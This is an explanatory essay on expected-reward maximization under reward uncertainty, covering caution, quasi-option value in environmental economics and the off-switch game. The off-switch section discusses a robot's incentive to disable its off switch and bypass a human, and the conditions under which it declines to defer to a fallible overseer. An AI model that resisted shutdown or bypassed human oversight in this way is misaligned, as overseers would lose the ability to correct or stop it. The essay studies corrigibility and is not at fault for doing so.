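# Why maximizing expected reward under reward uncertainty need not make an agent cautious

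## Why a risk-neutral agent acts on the average reward

An AI agent faces reward uncertainty when it does not know exactly what the person it serves wants. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, measuring how good it is to that person. In the standard setting, a designer writes one reward function and the agent treats it as correct. Because designers forget things, some AI safety researchers would rather give the agent a range of candidate reward functions and a probability for each.

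Uncertainty about reward does not by itself make an agent cautious. Caution here means avoiding, delaying or asking about an action that the agent could take at once and whose effects may be bad or irreversible. For example, a person who is unsure whether the papers on a desk are rubbish will usually ask before throwing them out. An agent that only maximizes expected reward behaves exactly as it would if it knew the average of the candidate reward functions to be correct. If an uncertain agent does hold back, something else in its design or beliefs is responsible.

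### A shortcut across an unfamiliar tile

Suppose a delivery robot can take its usual route, which has a reward of 0, or a shortcut that saves 2 units of effort. The shortcut crosses a kind of tile the robot has never encountered. With probability 0.9, the tile is ordinary flooring and there is no penalty for crossing it. With probability 0.1, it is something the owner cares about, such as a half-dry mosaic, and the penalty is 15.

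The robot has two candidate reward functions. One has probability 0.9 and makes the shortcut worth +2, and the other has probability 0.1 and makes it worth −13. These probabilities form the robot's posterior, the distribution over reward functions that it holds after taking its evidence into account. The shortcut's expected value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−13) = +0.5. This is greater than 0, so the robot crosses.

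Averaging the candidates in this way for every option gives a single reward function, the posterior mean reward. A second robot that was certain this was the true reward would also value the shortcut at +0.5 and cross, so an observer could not tell the two robots apart. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they rank options by expected value alone, with no extra penalty for spread or bad cases.

### Swapping the two averages

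The same thing happens over long sequences of decisions, though the argument needs a few definitions. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The expected return of a policy is its average total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

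Fix a policy π, and let u(s, a) be the discounted number of times that an agent following π expects to take action a in state s. The expected return under a reward function R is then

V(π, R) = Σ u(s, a) × R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the return in this form. The term u depends on the policy and on the transition probabilities. R does not appear in it.

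Now let R be uncertain, and write E for the average over the posterior. A risk-neutral agent ranks policies by

E[V(π, R)] = E[Σ u(s, a) × R(s, a)].

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and u is the same number whichever reward function is correct, so E can move inside:

E[V(π, R)] = Σ u(s, a) × E[R(s, a)] = V(π, R̄),

where R̄ is the posterior mean reward. The agent has two averages to take, one over what the world might do and one over what the person might want, and the order makes no difference. The equality holds for every policy, so the uncertain agent and the agent certain of R̄ rank all policies identically. Widening the uncertainty while keeping R̄ fixed changes nothing at all.

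Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 conference paper, *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the proof that later authors usually cite. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. Many reward functions typically fit the same behavior, so Ramachandran and Amir infer a probability distribution over them and ask how a learner should act on it. They note that, for a fixed policy, the value of each state is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor γ. A policy's expected value therefore equals its value under the mean reward, so the best policy is the optimal policy for the mean reward.

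Their theorem is slightly stronger than the proof supports. It says that the mean-reward policy minimizes the expected gap between the value of the learner's policy and the best attainable value, when the gaps in each state are combined into one number by any of a family of norms. This is true for the sum of the gaps but not for the largest gap. Suppose there are two states, a hall and a yard, and two equally likely reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The mean-reward policy loses 1 in the hall if R₁ is correct, loses 1 in the yard if R₂ is correct, and otherwise loses nothing, so its largest loss is always 1. Another choice in the hall might lose nothing under R₁ and 1.1 under R₂. Its average loss in the hall is higher (0.55 against 0.5), but both losses now occur under R₂, so the expected largest loss drops to 0.55. This error does not affect the result about expected return.

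*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the result in terms of regret, the shortfall against the best policy for the true reward function. When the transition probabilities are known, the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward function minimizes expected regret. Minimizing expected regret is equivalent to maximizing expected reward because the agent's policy does not affect the best attainable value, against which regret is measured.

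Research on uncertain rewards long predates 2007. Silver studied them at MIT in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), and Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues place his work among the first extensions of Bayesian methods to sequential problems with many states. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues call the mean-reward result "well known" in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), but *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proves it again by adapting the 2007 theorem.

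### The conditions

The agent's objective has to be linear in reward for the average to determine its choice. Expected return is linear, but an objective that penalizes spread is not. The standard deviation of the shortcut's value is 4.5, so an agent that ranks options by the mean minus k standard deviations values the shortcut at 0.5 − 4.5k, and goes round once k exceeds 0.11. An agent certain of +0.5 has no spread to penalize and crosses for any k. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) added a non-linear step in *Inverse Reward Design* because maximizing expected reward would, they write, "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve".

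A non-linear objective makes reward uncertainty matter, but it need not make the agent cautious. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) want systems such as language models to give varied answers, and observe that standard training on a distribution of reward functions often collapses to average behavior. They instead sample several answers and score the set by its best member under each reward function, a non-linear objective that favors variety. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, each gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to the other, and the system gets two independent tries. If it always gives the same answer, it scores 0.5 on average. If it picks each answer half the time, it scores 0.75, which is the best possible. Under plain expected reward, every mixture of the two answers scores 0.5.

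This argument requires that nothing the agent observes later gives it information about the reward. If the robot can learn, its future path depends on which reward function is correct, so u is no longer a fixed number and E cannot move past it. Suppose the robot can first ask the owner about the tile and get a reliable answer, which lowers its reward by 0.3. With probability 0.9 it hears that the tile is ordinary and crosses for 2; otherwise it goes round for 0. The expected reward of asking is 0.9 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.5, three times that of crossing at once. Asking would still be better than crossing at once if it lowered the reward by any amount less than 1.3.

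When u and R vary together, the average of their product is the product of their averages plus their covariance. The robot that asks crosses exactly when crossing is good, and the covariance term is what it gains by doing so. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' explanation of why an agent might leave its off switch alone depends on u and R varying together, a condition they state directly.

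The last condition is that, if the transition probabilities are also uncertain, beliefs about them must be independent of beliefs about reward. Suppose crossing normally takes one step, but with probability 0.1 the tile is sticky and crossing takes three, and suppose the possible harm of 15 applies at every step. If stickiness and harm are independent, the expected harm is 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, the shortcut is worth +0.2, and the robot crosses. If the harmful tile is the sticky one, the expected harm is 0.1 × 3 × 15 = 4.5 and the shortcut is worth −2.5, even though the mean reward per step and the mean number of steps are the same in both cases.

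Whether independence is reasonable depends on the problem. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) explicitly assumes it, so its method can sample rewards and transitions separately. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) allow arbitrary correlations and consider them usually necessary for safe exploration. They also show that averaging the dynamics is hazardous in a way that averaging rewards is not. For example, a robot may believe that a door is equally likely to open at the first push or never to open. In the averaged model, each push works half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing is sure to get out. In reality, it has an even chance of staying locked in. The theorem justifies averaging the candidate rewards but not the dynamics.

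### The average can be timid or reckless

If the probability that the tile is harmful rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the shortcut's expected value falls to 2 − 3 = −1, so the robot goes round. It is still risk-neutral and still cannot learn anything; only its beliefs have changed. The robot switches at a probability of 2/15, or about 0.13.

The new behavior is cautious by the definition above, but maximizing the mean reward does not generally make an agent cautious. If the tile has one chance in a thousand of costing 3,000, the robot will go round it every day to avoid a harm that is almost certainly not there. If the tile instead has a probability of 0.9 of costing 10 and a probability of 0.1 of being worth 100 to the owner, the shortcut is worth 2 − 9 + 10 = +3, and the robot crosses a tile that it believes is 90% likely to be harmful. Brown and colleagues warn that policies that ignore risk can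 be too aggressive. That is a fair complaint against maximizing expected reward, but the first example shows that the same method can also be too cautious.

The best action under the average reward may also be one that is not best under any candidate reward function. Suppose a robot must choose between a left door, a right door and a window. One reward function gives them 10, 0 and 6, and an equally likely one gives them 0, 10 and 6. The means are 5, 5 and 6, so the robot chooses the window. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a similar objection to the posterior mean in inverse reinforcement learning, that its optimal policy can be inconsistent with what the demonstrator did. This counts against using the mean to reconstruct the demonstrator's motives, but it is a weaker objection to using the mean to choose actions, because an action that is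 not best under any single candidate can still have the highest expected reward.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change the choices of an agent that is certain of it, because the ranking of options stays the same. It can change the choices of an agent that averages over several candidate reward functions. If every number in the candidate that penalizes the tile is doubled, the shortcut is worth −26 under that candidate and the mean becomes 1.8 − 2.6 = −0.8, so the robot goes around. A factor of 1.4 would be enough. Doubling a candidate's scale affects the choice exactly as doubling its odds would, so a designer who sets the probabilities carefully but leaves the scales to chance has not controlled how much weight each candidate gets.

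Ramachandran and Amir point out that one can rescale the rewards after computing the mean without changing the optimal policy. This is true but doesn't help here, because the problem with scale arises before the averaging. The expert's behavior doesn't determine the scale either. In their model, the probability that the expert picks an action grows exponentially with α times the action's long-run value, where α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. Doubling all the rewards and halving α leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. The data therefore constrain only the product of α and the rewards, and separating the two depends on the modeler's assumptions about α and the prior.

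Adding a constant to every option's reward under one candidate reward function doesn't change a risk-neutral agent's choice, because every option's mean moves by the same amount. It can change the choice of an agent that plans for the worst case, so the zero point of each candidate matters a lot for that agent.

### Where caution comes from

Discussions of reward uncertainty often conflate different mechanisms. One is the value of information, the gain in expected reward from learning something before choosing rather than after. A related one is option value, the gain from keeping choices open until the agent knows more. Both follow from maximizing expected reward whenever the agent can expect to learn, as in the 0.3 question, so nobody has to program them in.

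But the value of information does not always hold an agent back. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) models a choice between two rewards, one of which the decision maker must estimate from a series of noisy observations. Waiting is often optimal, particularly when the rewards are hard to tell apart at first and waiting loses little. But when the quality of observation depends on position, it can be optimal to approach the uncertain reward purely to get a better look, even while it seems somewhat worse. Similarly, the chance to get information can lead the robot to take the shortcut. At a harm probability of 0.2, the robot never crosses if it cannot ask. If it can ask, and asking reduces its reward by 0.3, then asking has an expected reward of 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3, and the robot ends up on the tile four times out of five.

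Risk aversion means giving up some expected value to reduce spread or protect against bad cases, and a designer has to add it deliberately. Its extreme form is worst-case planning, which chooses the option with the highest value under the least favorable reward function in a given set. A worst-case planner values the shortcut at −13 however small the chance of harm, as long as the harmful candidate stays in the set. Brown and colleagues consider this too cautious for a vacuuming robot that meets a strange pattern on the floor, and also mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They propose blending expected return with conditional value at risk, the average over only the worst share of cases. For the shortcut, the worst half of the probability consists of a 0.1 chance of −13 and a 0.4 chance of +2, which averages to −1, so an agent that considered only that half would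 go round. It would cross only if it considered more than the worst three quarters.

Learning can also reduce risk aversion over time. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) describes an agent that hedges against a range of plausible dynamics, which narrows as its beliefs sharpen. In the paper's worked example, the agent holds back until it is confident, then switches to the efficient action at a clear threshold. This uncertainty is about the environment rather than the reward, but the pattern matters for both. Hedging makes this agent cautious, and learning only removes the caution, whereas the robot that can ask a question holds back only because it might learn something.

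The theorem takes the posterior as given, but the posterior may be badly wrong. An agent that compares thousands of options and takes the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose one that it overrates, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The natural remedy is to correct the estimates, and to correct some more than others, since lowering all of them equally changes no choice. The agent can then go back to maximizing the mean. The correction may well steer the agent away from unfamiliar options, but it does so by changing R̄.

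An agent can have a more substantive reason to believe that things are best left as they are. People have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change made without their involvement is more likely to hurt than to help. An agent that starts with this belief expects a low average reward from unfamiliar changes and avoids them, as the robot does when the chance of harm is 0.2.

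### Two checks

An agent can show the same hesitation because it expects to learn more about the reward, because it is risk-averse, or because its beliefs favor the status quo. Two checks help tell these causes apart. The first replaces the posterior with its mean, so that the agent becomes certain of R̄, and tests whether its behavior changes. The second restores the posterior, removes every opportunity to learn more about the reward, and tests whether the caution remains.

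| Version of the shortcut | What the robot does | If certain of the mean reward | If unable to learn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability 0.1, nothing added | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| Harm probability 0.1, may ask for 0.3 | Asks, then crosses if the tile is ordinary | Crosses without asking | Crosses |
| Harm probability 0.1, mean minus 0.2 standard deviations | Goes round | Crosses | Goes round |
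| Harm probability 0.2, nothing added | Goes round | Goes round | Goes round |

The two checks are to make the robot certain of the mean reward and to remove its chance to learn. If the robot hesitates because it might learn something, either check stops the hesitation. A robot certain of the mean would gain nothing by giving up 0.3 for an answer that could not change its decision. If the robot hesitates because it is risk-averse, certainty stops the hesitation, since no spread is left, but removing the chance to learn does not. If the robot goes around in every column, the cause is R̄ itself, which depends on the prior, the evidence and the scale of each candidate reward.

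The checks cannot distinguish risk aversion from correlation between reward and dynamics. A robot that expects the harmful tile to be the sticky one goes round it even with no prospect of learning, but crosses it if given the mean reward and independent dynamics, just as a risk-averse robot would. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the objective contains a penalty. A proposal may also combine several sources of caution, in which case removing one leaves some caution behind, and the checks have to be run again on what is left.

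## Developing a wilderness: irreversible choices and the value of waiting

The robot that could ask about the tile held back because it expected an answer. In the 1970s, economists found a similar reason to wait when deciding whether to build on a wilderness now or leave it for a while, if nobody yet knows how much people will value it and nobody can restore it afterwards. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that even a risk-neutral planner has a reason to wait when it may learn more later.

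### A tract of land and two periods

Suppose that developing the land yields 1 in the first period. In the second period, developed land yields +6 if the wilderness turns out to matter little and −4 if it turns out to be precious, and the two are equally likely. Preserved land yields 0 in both periods. The planner can develop at once or wait and decide in the second period, but cannot undo development.

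Developing now is worth 1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2. Waiting gives up the first period's 1. If the planner learns nothing before the second period, it will face the same average of +1, develop then, and end up with 1. If it learns the truth, it will develop only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3. A risk-neutral planner therefore develops at once if it expects no news and waits if it expects to learn the truth, even though its beliefs about the land are the same in both cases.

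The difference between 3 and 1 is the quasi-option value of leaving the land alone. The OECD describes this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) defines it for any first-period decision as the expected value of the best later choice made with the news minus the value of the best later choice made without it. This is 0 for developing, which leaves no later choice to improve, and 2 for waiting. The prefix "quasi" distinguishes this quantity from an older notion of option value that depends on risk aversion.

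Analysts often replace an uncertain future payoff with its average, here +1, just as the mean-reward agent does. They then value developing at 2 and waiting at 1, and recommend developing. Adding the quasi-option value of 2 raises the value of waiting to 3, which correctly ranks it above developing. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) distinguishes this correction from the value of information in the decision as a whole. In the example, the value of information is only 1, because waiting for news is worth 3 and a planner that expected no news would develop for 2.

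### What the wait depends on

The planner waits only if it expects new information, that information could change its later choice, and developing now would rule out that choice. The example has already shown what happens when the planner expects no new information.

To see the second, suppose the news is an ecological survey that gives the right answer with probability q, whichever case is true. The planner will develop in the second period if the probability of the good case is above 0.4. Up to q = 0.6, even a discouraging survey leaves that probability at 0.4 or higher, so the planner would develop whatever the result, and waiting is still worth 1. At q = 0.7, the survey is useful and waiting is worth 1.5, but the gain is too small to make up for the first period's lost income. A risk-neutral planner waits only when q exceeds 0.8, even though the survey is informative whenever q is above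 0.5.

The third condition fails if the planner can restore the land for free. It can then develop now, collect 1, and undo the development if the news is bad, which is worth 1 + 3 = 4. Waiting is still worth 3. The planner learns as much either way, so waiting has no advantage. If restoration costs r, developing now is worth 4 − r/2, which is better than waiting only if r is below 2. Delay can therefore be optimal even when the damage is reversible. If r is 3, the planner waits, even though it would choose to restore the land if it had developed it and the news were bad.

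When the only choice is whether to develop now or wait, expecting better information never weakens the case for waiting. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that a planner that would wait for one source of information would also wait for a better one, meaning one that every decision maker would do at least as well by consulting. Developing leaves nothing to decide later, so better information cannot change the value of developing and can only raise the value of waiting. The argument works for any utility function, with or without risk aversion. Epstein calls the result trivial to derive, but it is the clearest case of expected learning making a planner cautious.

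### When acting is the way to learn

Epstein's proof requires that the information arrives whatever the planner does. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning" and point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. When an agent can learn only by acting, the value of information can favor acting over waiting.

Take the shortcut again, with a 0.2 chance that the tile is harmful, so that one crossing is worth −1. Suppose now that the robot has ten trips to make, that it has nobody to ask, and that crossing once reveals what the tile is. On the first trip it expects to lose 1. With probability 0.8 it finds ordinary flooring and uses the shortcut for the other nine trips, gaining 2 each time. With probability 0.2 it finds that it has done harm, and goes round from then on. The plan is worth

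−1 + 0.8 × 9 × 2 = 13.4,

against 0 for always going round. The robot crosses.

If crossing revealed nothing, ten crossings would be worth −10 and the robot would stay off the tile. A robot that was certain of the mean reward would stay off too. The uncertain robot that expects to learn from crossing is the least careful of the three because of that expectation. Two planned trips would be enough to make the first crossing worthwhile, since −1 + 1.6 is positive. The robot goes round if the possible harm is greater than 10 for a single trip, or greater than 82 for ten trips.

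The same can happen with land. Suppose that only building reveals whether the wilderness is precious, and that payoffs are proportional to the area built on. Preserving everything in the first period is worth 1 and developing everything is worth 2. Developing a tenth brings in 0.1 now, followed by 6 if the wilderness turns out not to be precious and the planner builds on the rest, or −0.4 if it is precious and the planner stops. The expected total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 2.9, so the planner irreversibly develops part of the wilderness as an experiment.

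### How much to develop

Most decisions about land or pollution are about how much to develop or emit, as well as whether to do so at all. Hanemann notes that some conclusions about option value need modification when development is a matter of degree. Epstein's theorem covers such choices. Let x be the size of the first-period act, and let J(x, p) be the best expected value the planner can reach given x and its beliefs p at the time of the second decision. The planner picks the x at which the slope of J with respect to x is zero on average over the beliefs it may come to hold. Better information spreads those beliefs out but leaves their average unchanged. If the slope is a concave function of beliefs, spreading them lowers its average, so the planner chooses a smaller x. If the slope is convex, the planner chooses a larger x. If it is neither, some improvements in information raise x and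 others lower it.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave over farmland for highways in either of two periods but can never turn highway back into farmland. An extra acre left unpaved affects the second period only if the planner will then want to keep all its remaining farmland, since otherwise it would pave the acre anyway. The slope with respect to the area left unpaved is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function of beliefs. This is convex, so better information never leads to more paving in the first period. As with the weak ecological survey, information that would not change the planner's second-period choice does not affect its first-period choice.

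In Epstein's savings problem, the prospect of better information can instead favor the irreversible choice. A consumer with fixed wealth decides how much to spend now, and expects to learn something about the return on later savings before deciding how much to spend in the second period. Spending can't be undone. Better information makes it more worthwhile to carry wealth forward, because the consumer will use that wealth better, but it also makes the consumer better off overall, which is a reason to spend more today. Epstein uses a utility function with constant relative risk aversion α, meaning the consumer is equally averse to gambling a given percentage of wealth at every level of wealth. Better information raises first-period saving if α is below 1, lowers it if α is above 1, and makes no difference if α is exactly 1 (logarithmic utility).

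### The condition on the utility function

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask the same question about the precautionary principle, the rule in the Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In their model, society consumes an amount c₁ of a good now and c₂ later. The good may turn out to be toxic. A fraction δ of the early consumption remains harmful, and each unit of accumulated consumption costs x units of consumption in the second period, where x is unknown. Society maximizes

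u(c₁) + E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))],

and expects research to tell it something about x before it chooses c₂. The question is whether better research should make it consume less in the first period.

Whether better information lowers c₁ depends on two properties of the utility function v. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how much society dislikes uncertainty in its consumption. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how strongly that uncertainty leads it to save beforehand. If the risk is small, or if x can take only two values, better information lowers c₁ if and only if P ≥ 2A at every level of consumption.

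The factor of 2 comes from two opposing effects. Better information lets society adjust its later consumption to the facts, which makes it richer on average and so encourages consumption today. Gollier and colleagues call this the wealth effect. The opposing precautionary effect arises because adjusting to the facts also makes later consumption vary more with the news, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less today.

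For a small risk the two are easy to compare. Suppose that society's exposure to x gives its later consumption a variance of s. If society has chosen that exposure optimally, the expected gain from it is about A × s. The gain lowers marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, by a proportion of about A²s. The spread raises it by about ½APs. The net change is

½As(P − 2A).

Better information makes s larger on average. If P is greater than 2A, the marginal value of later consumption rises, and society consumes less now because the residue would reduce later consumption. If P is less than 2A, society consumes more now.

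Under constant relative risk aversion, the condition is that the coefficient is at most 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings problem. The condition fails for exponential utility, where P equals A, so a society with that utility function takes fewer precautions when it expects to learn more. Gollier and colleagues report that empirical estimates of relative risk aversion run from 0.1 to 100, so in practice learning could increase or reduce precaution. They also prove that the condition determines the direction of this effect for every possible risk only if risk tolerance (the reciprocal of A) is linear in consumption. For any other utility function, learning increases precaution for some risks and sources of information and reduces it for others.

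In this model, irreversibility means that society can't consume a negative amount later to remove what it has already released. Adding this constraint strengthens precaution when P ≥ 2A. In a numerical example with a square-root utility function, which satisfies this condition, moving from no information to moderately informative research cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to under 2 with it. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the constraint and the shape of the utility function have opposing effects. A little more information then slightly lowers early consumption when research is not very informative, but raises it when research is more informative.

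### Emitting more because the answer is coming

The prospect of learning can make even a risk-neutral planner less cautious. Suppose that emitting e units of a pollutant in a period brings a benefit of e − e²/2, and that total emissions S over two periods do harm of x × S²/2, where x is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risk-neutral planner that will learn nothing acts as if x were 0.5 and emits 0.5 in each period. If the planner will learn x before the second period, it emits 0.6 in the first, then 1 if x is 0 and 0.2 if x is 1. An early unit of emissions does less expected damage in this case because the planner can cut back sharply if x is 1.

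Some economists had inferred from the 1974 results that the prospect of better climate science calls for cutting emissions more today. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, show that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem does not settle the question. When they added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical climate model, they found that for most parameter values the prospect of better information about damages calls for less abatement now. Karp and Zhang (2005), in *Regulation with Anticipated Learning about Environmental Damages*, prove that anticipated learning reduces first-period abatement when costs and damages are quadratic, for a general learning process. They find that the reduction is significant when they calibrate their model to global warming. If the regulator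 later learns that damages are higher than it had thought, it eventually abates more.

Salanié and Treich work out the exact condition for the Ulph and Ulph model. Let D be the damage as a function of total emissions, and let A and P be risk aversion and prudence computed from the benefit function of the second period. Better information raises emissions today if

(2A − P) + (2D″/D′ − D‴/D″)

is positive. The first bracket is the comparison from the precautionary principle again, although this planner is risk-neutral about x. A and P here describe how quickly the benefits of emitting level off. With quadratic functions the third derivatives are zero, so the expression is positive and learning reduces precaution. With suitable logarithmic functions it is zero, and with suitable square-root functions it is negative.

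The form of the irreversibility also matters. In the forest problem that Arrow and Fisher studied, nobody can replant. Salanié and Treich replace that rule with costs that rise smoothly as the planner cuts more. The planner is still risk-neutral, but whether expecting to learn makes it cut less in the first period then depends on the third derivatives of the cost function.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think that such findings make the case for waiting look weaker than it is. They argue that the condition of Gollier and colleagues is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure does not prove that learning makes a planner less careful in a particular problem. They are right about a single problem with a given source of information. A rule that covers every source still needs the condition, because by Epstein's theorem, some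 improvement in information will make the planner less careful without it. Narain and colleagues regard the true exceptions as special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later version of their argument, identifies one exception as a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning a strong preference for even consumption over time. In Epstein's savings problem that elasticity is 1/α, so it is low for any α well above 1, and many of the estimates that Gollier and colleagues mention are in that range.

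## The off-switch game

In the wilderness example, the planner only had to wait for information. In the off-switch game, the information comes from a person who can also stop the agent, and the agent has to decide whether to let her.

A robot that is certain of its reward function has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, even if it has no survival instinct, because it collects no reward once it is off. As Stuart Russell, one of the game's four authors, has said, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about reward could make a robot corrigible without anyone programming it to respect the switch.

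### Act, switch off or ask

The robot is considering a single act whose value to the human is U. It can act immediately, which yields U, and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the act and wait for the human either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the robot off, which yields 0. The human knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over it. The robot aims to maximize U on the human's behalf, so both want the same thing.

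Suppose the human always decides correctly. Let G be the expected gain from the good cases, which is the probability of each case with U above 0 times its value, added up. Let L be the expected loss from the bad cases, calculated the same way and written as a positive number. Acting at once is worth G − L and switching off is worth 0. Proposing is worth G, because the human stops the act in every bad case. The advantage of proposing over the better of the other two options is therefore

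Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

Neither G nor L can be negative, so a robot facing a perfect human never does worse by proposing. If it gives some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, both are positive and proposing is strictly better. This is the paper's Theorem 1. It holds however confident the robot is, although a robot that puts the chance of harm at one in a million gains very little by proposing.

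In the shortcut example, crossing is the act and going round takes the place of switching off. The good case adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the expected reward of crossing at once, and the bad case subtracts 0.1 × 13 = 1.3, which leaves 0.5. Proposing is worth 1.8, so Δ is 1.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected reward. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is positive or negative, and it uses that information by letting her decide.

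Being able to ask a human can also make a robot bolder, as it did when the tile was harmful with probability 0.2. A robot that can rely on a perfect human has no reason to disable its switch or to switch itself off.

### A human who makes mistakes

Suppose that lightning, instead of the owner, determines whether a proposed crossing goes ahead, and that it goes ahead with probability p whatever the tile is. Proposing is then worth p × 0.5, which is less than the 0.5 from crossing at once unless p is 1. With p = 0.9, lightning stops the robot as often as a perfect owner would, one time in ten, but proposing is worth 0.45 instead of 1.8. The 1.35 difference is the covariance between the owner's approval and the reward, which is positive because the owner approves only good crossings. The robot has no incentive to defer to a chance event, whatever its beliefs, because p × (G − L) can never exceed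 the larger of G − L and 0.

Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. Proposing is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.1 × e × 13 = 1.8 − 3.1e.

This is greater than 0.5 as long as e is below about 0.42. In general, the robot defers when e is below min(G, L)/(G + L). The threshold is one half when acting and switching off look equally good, and it falls to zero as the robot becomes sure which is better. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer to a human who might err, and it is indifferent about deferring to one who never does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to show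 the child an off switch.

People may be more prone to one kind of error than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this by treating a human who sometimes errs as a perfectly rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Chance decides at the start which of the two the robot faces, so the usual methods for games between rational players apply. The robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the act is good, its average value when good, its average value when bad, and the human's reliability in each case. If the owner wrongly blocks a harmless crossing with probability e₁ and wrongly allows a harmful one with probability e₂, proposing is worth 1.8(1 − e₁) − 1.3e₂. An owner who never allows a harmful crossing can wrongly block up to 72% of the harmless ones before the robot stops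 asking. If the owner approves everything, proposing is worth 0.5, the same as crossing without asking.

This formula follows the paper's proof. The theorem as printed replaces one of the probabilities with its complement, so its condition for preferring to act can never hold and the robot would always defer.

Errors may also depend on what is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human whose probability of approving the act is

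π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

so she seldom gets important decisions wrong but is close to guessing when U is near 0. She is perfect when β is 0 and approves at random when β is infinite. In the shortcut example, the robot keeps deferring until β reaches about 20. By then, the owner blocks 48% of harmless crossings and allows 34% of harmful ones. This is an overall error rate of 46%, more than the robot tolerated when errors were equally common in both cases, because a larger share of her errors now fall on the cases where they do less damage.

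Theorem 2 gives the incentive when the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of the human's approval curve, or how quickly her probability of approving rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would do on its own. The second term is the robot's average loss if she overruled it at random. The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how closely her decisions follow the value of the act. For a normal distribution, this product equals the covariance between U and π(U), so the theorem is another form of the lightning argument. The covariance version holds for any beliefs. For the shortcut and a perfect owner, the formula gives 1.35 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.3, as before.

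Suppose the human is perfect and the mean is fixed at 0.5. With a standard deviation of 4.5, the same as for the shortcut, the robot gains 1.56 by deferring. With a standard deviation of 1 it gains 0.20, and with 0.1 it gains practically nothing. The spread matters here, unlike in the mean-reward result, because the human's answer resolves part of the uncertainty.

### Making the robot less sure

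A designer can strengthen the robot's incentive to defer by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examine this for a designer who builds robots for customers with varying tastes. Each customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what the act is worth to her, and the designer can program the robot to treat the signal as noisier than it is. But the average value the robot creates is highest when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and more uncertainty than that lowers it.

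In the shortcut example, suppose the owner errs with probability 0.45, which is above the threshold, so crossing at once is worth 0.5 and asking only 0.405. Now suppose a designer exaggerates the stakes, making the robot believe that crossing is worth +5 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. The mean is still 0.5, but the robot will now ask at error rates up to 0.47. It asks, expecting 0.675, and on average gets only 0.405.

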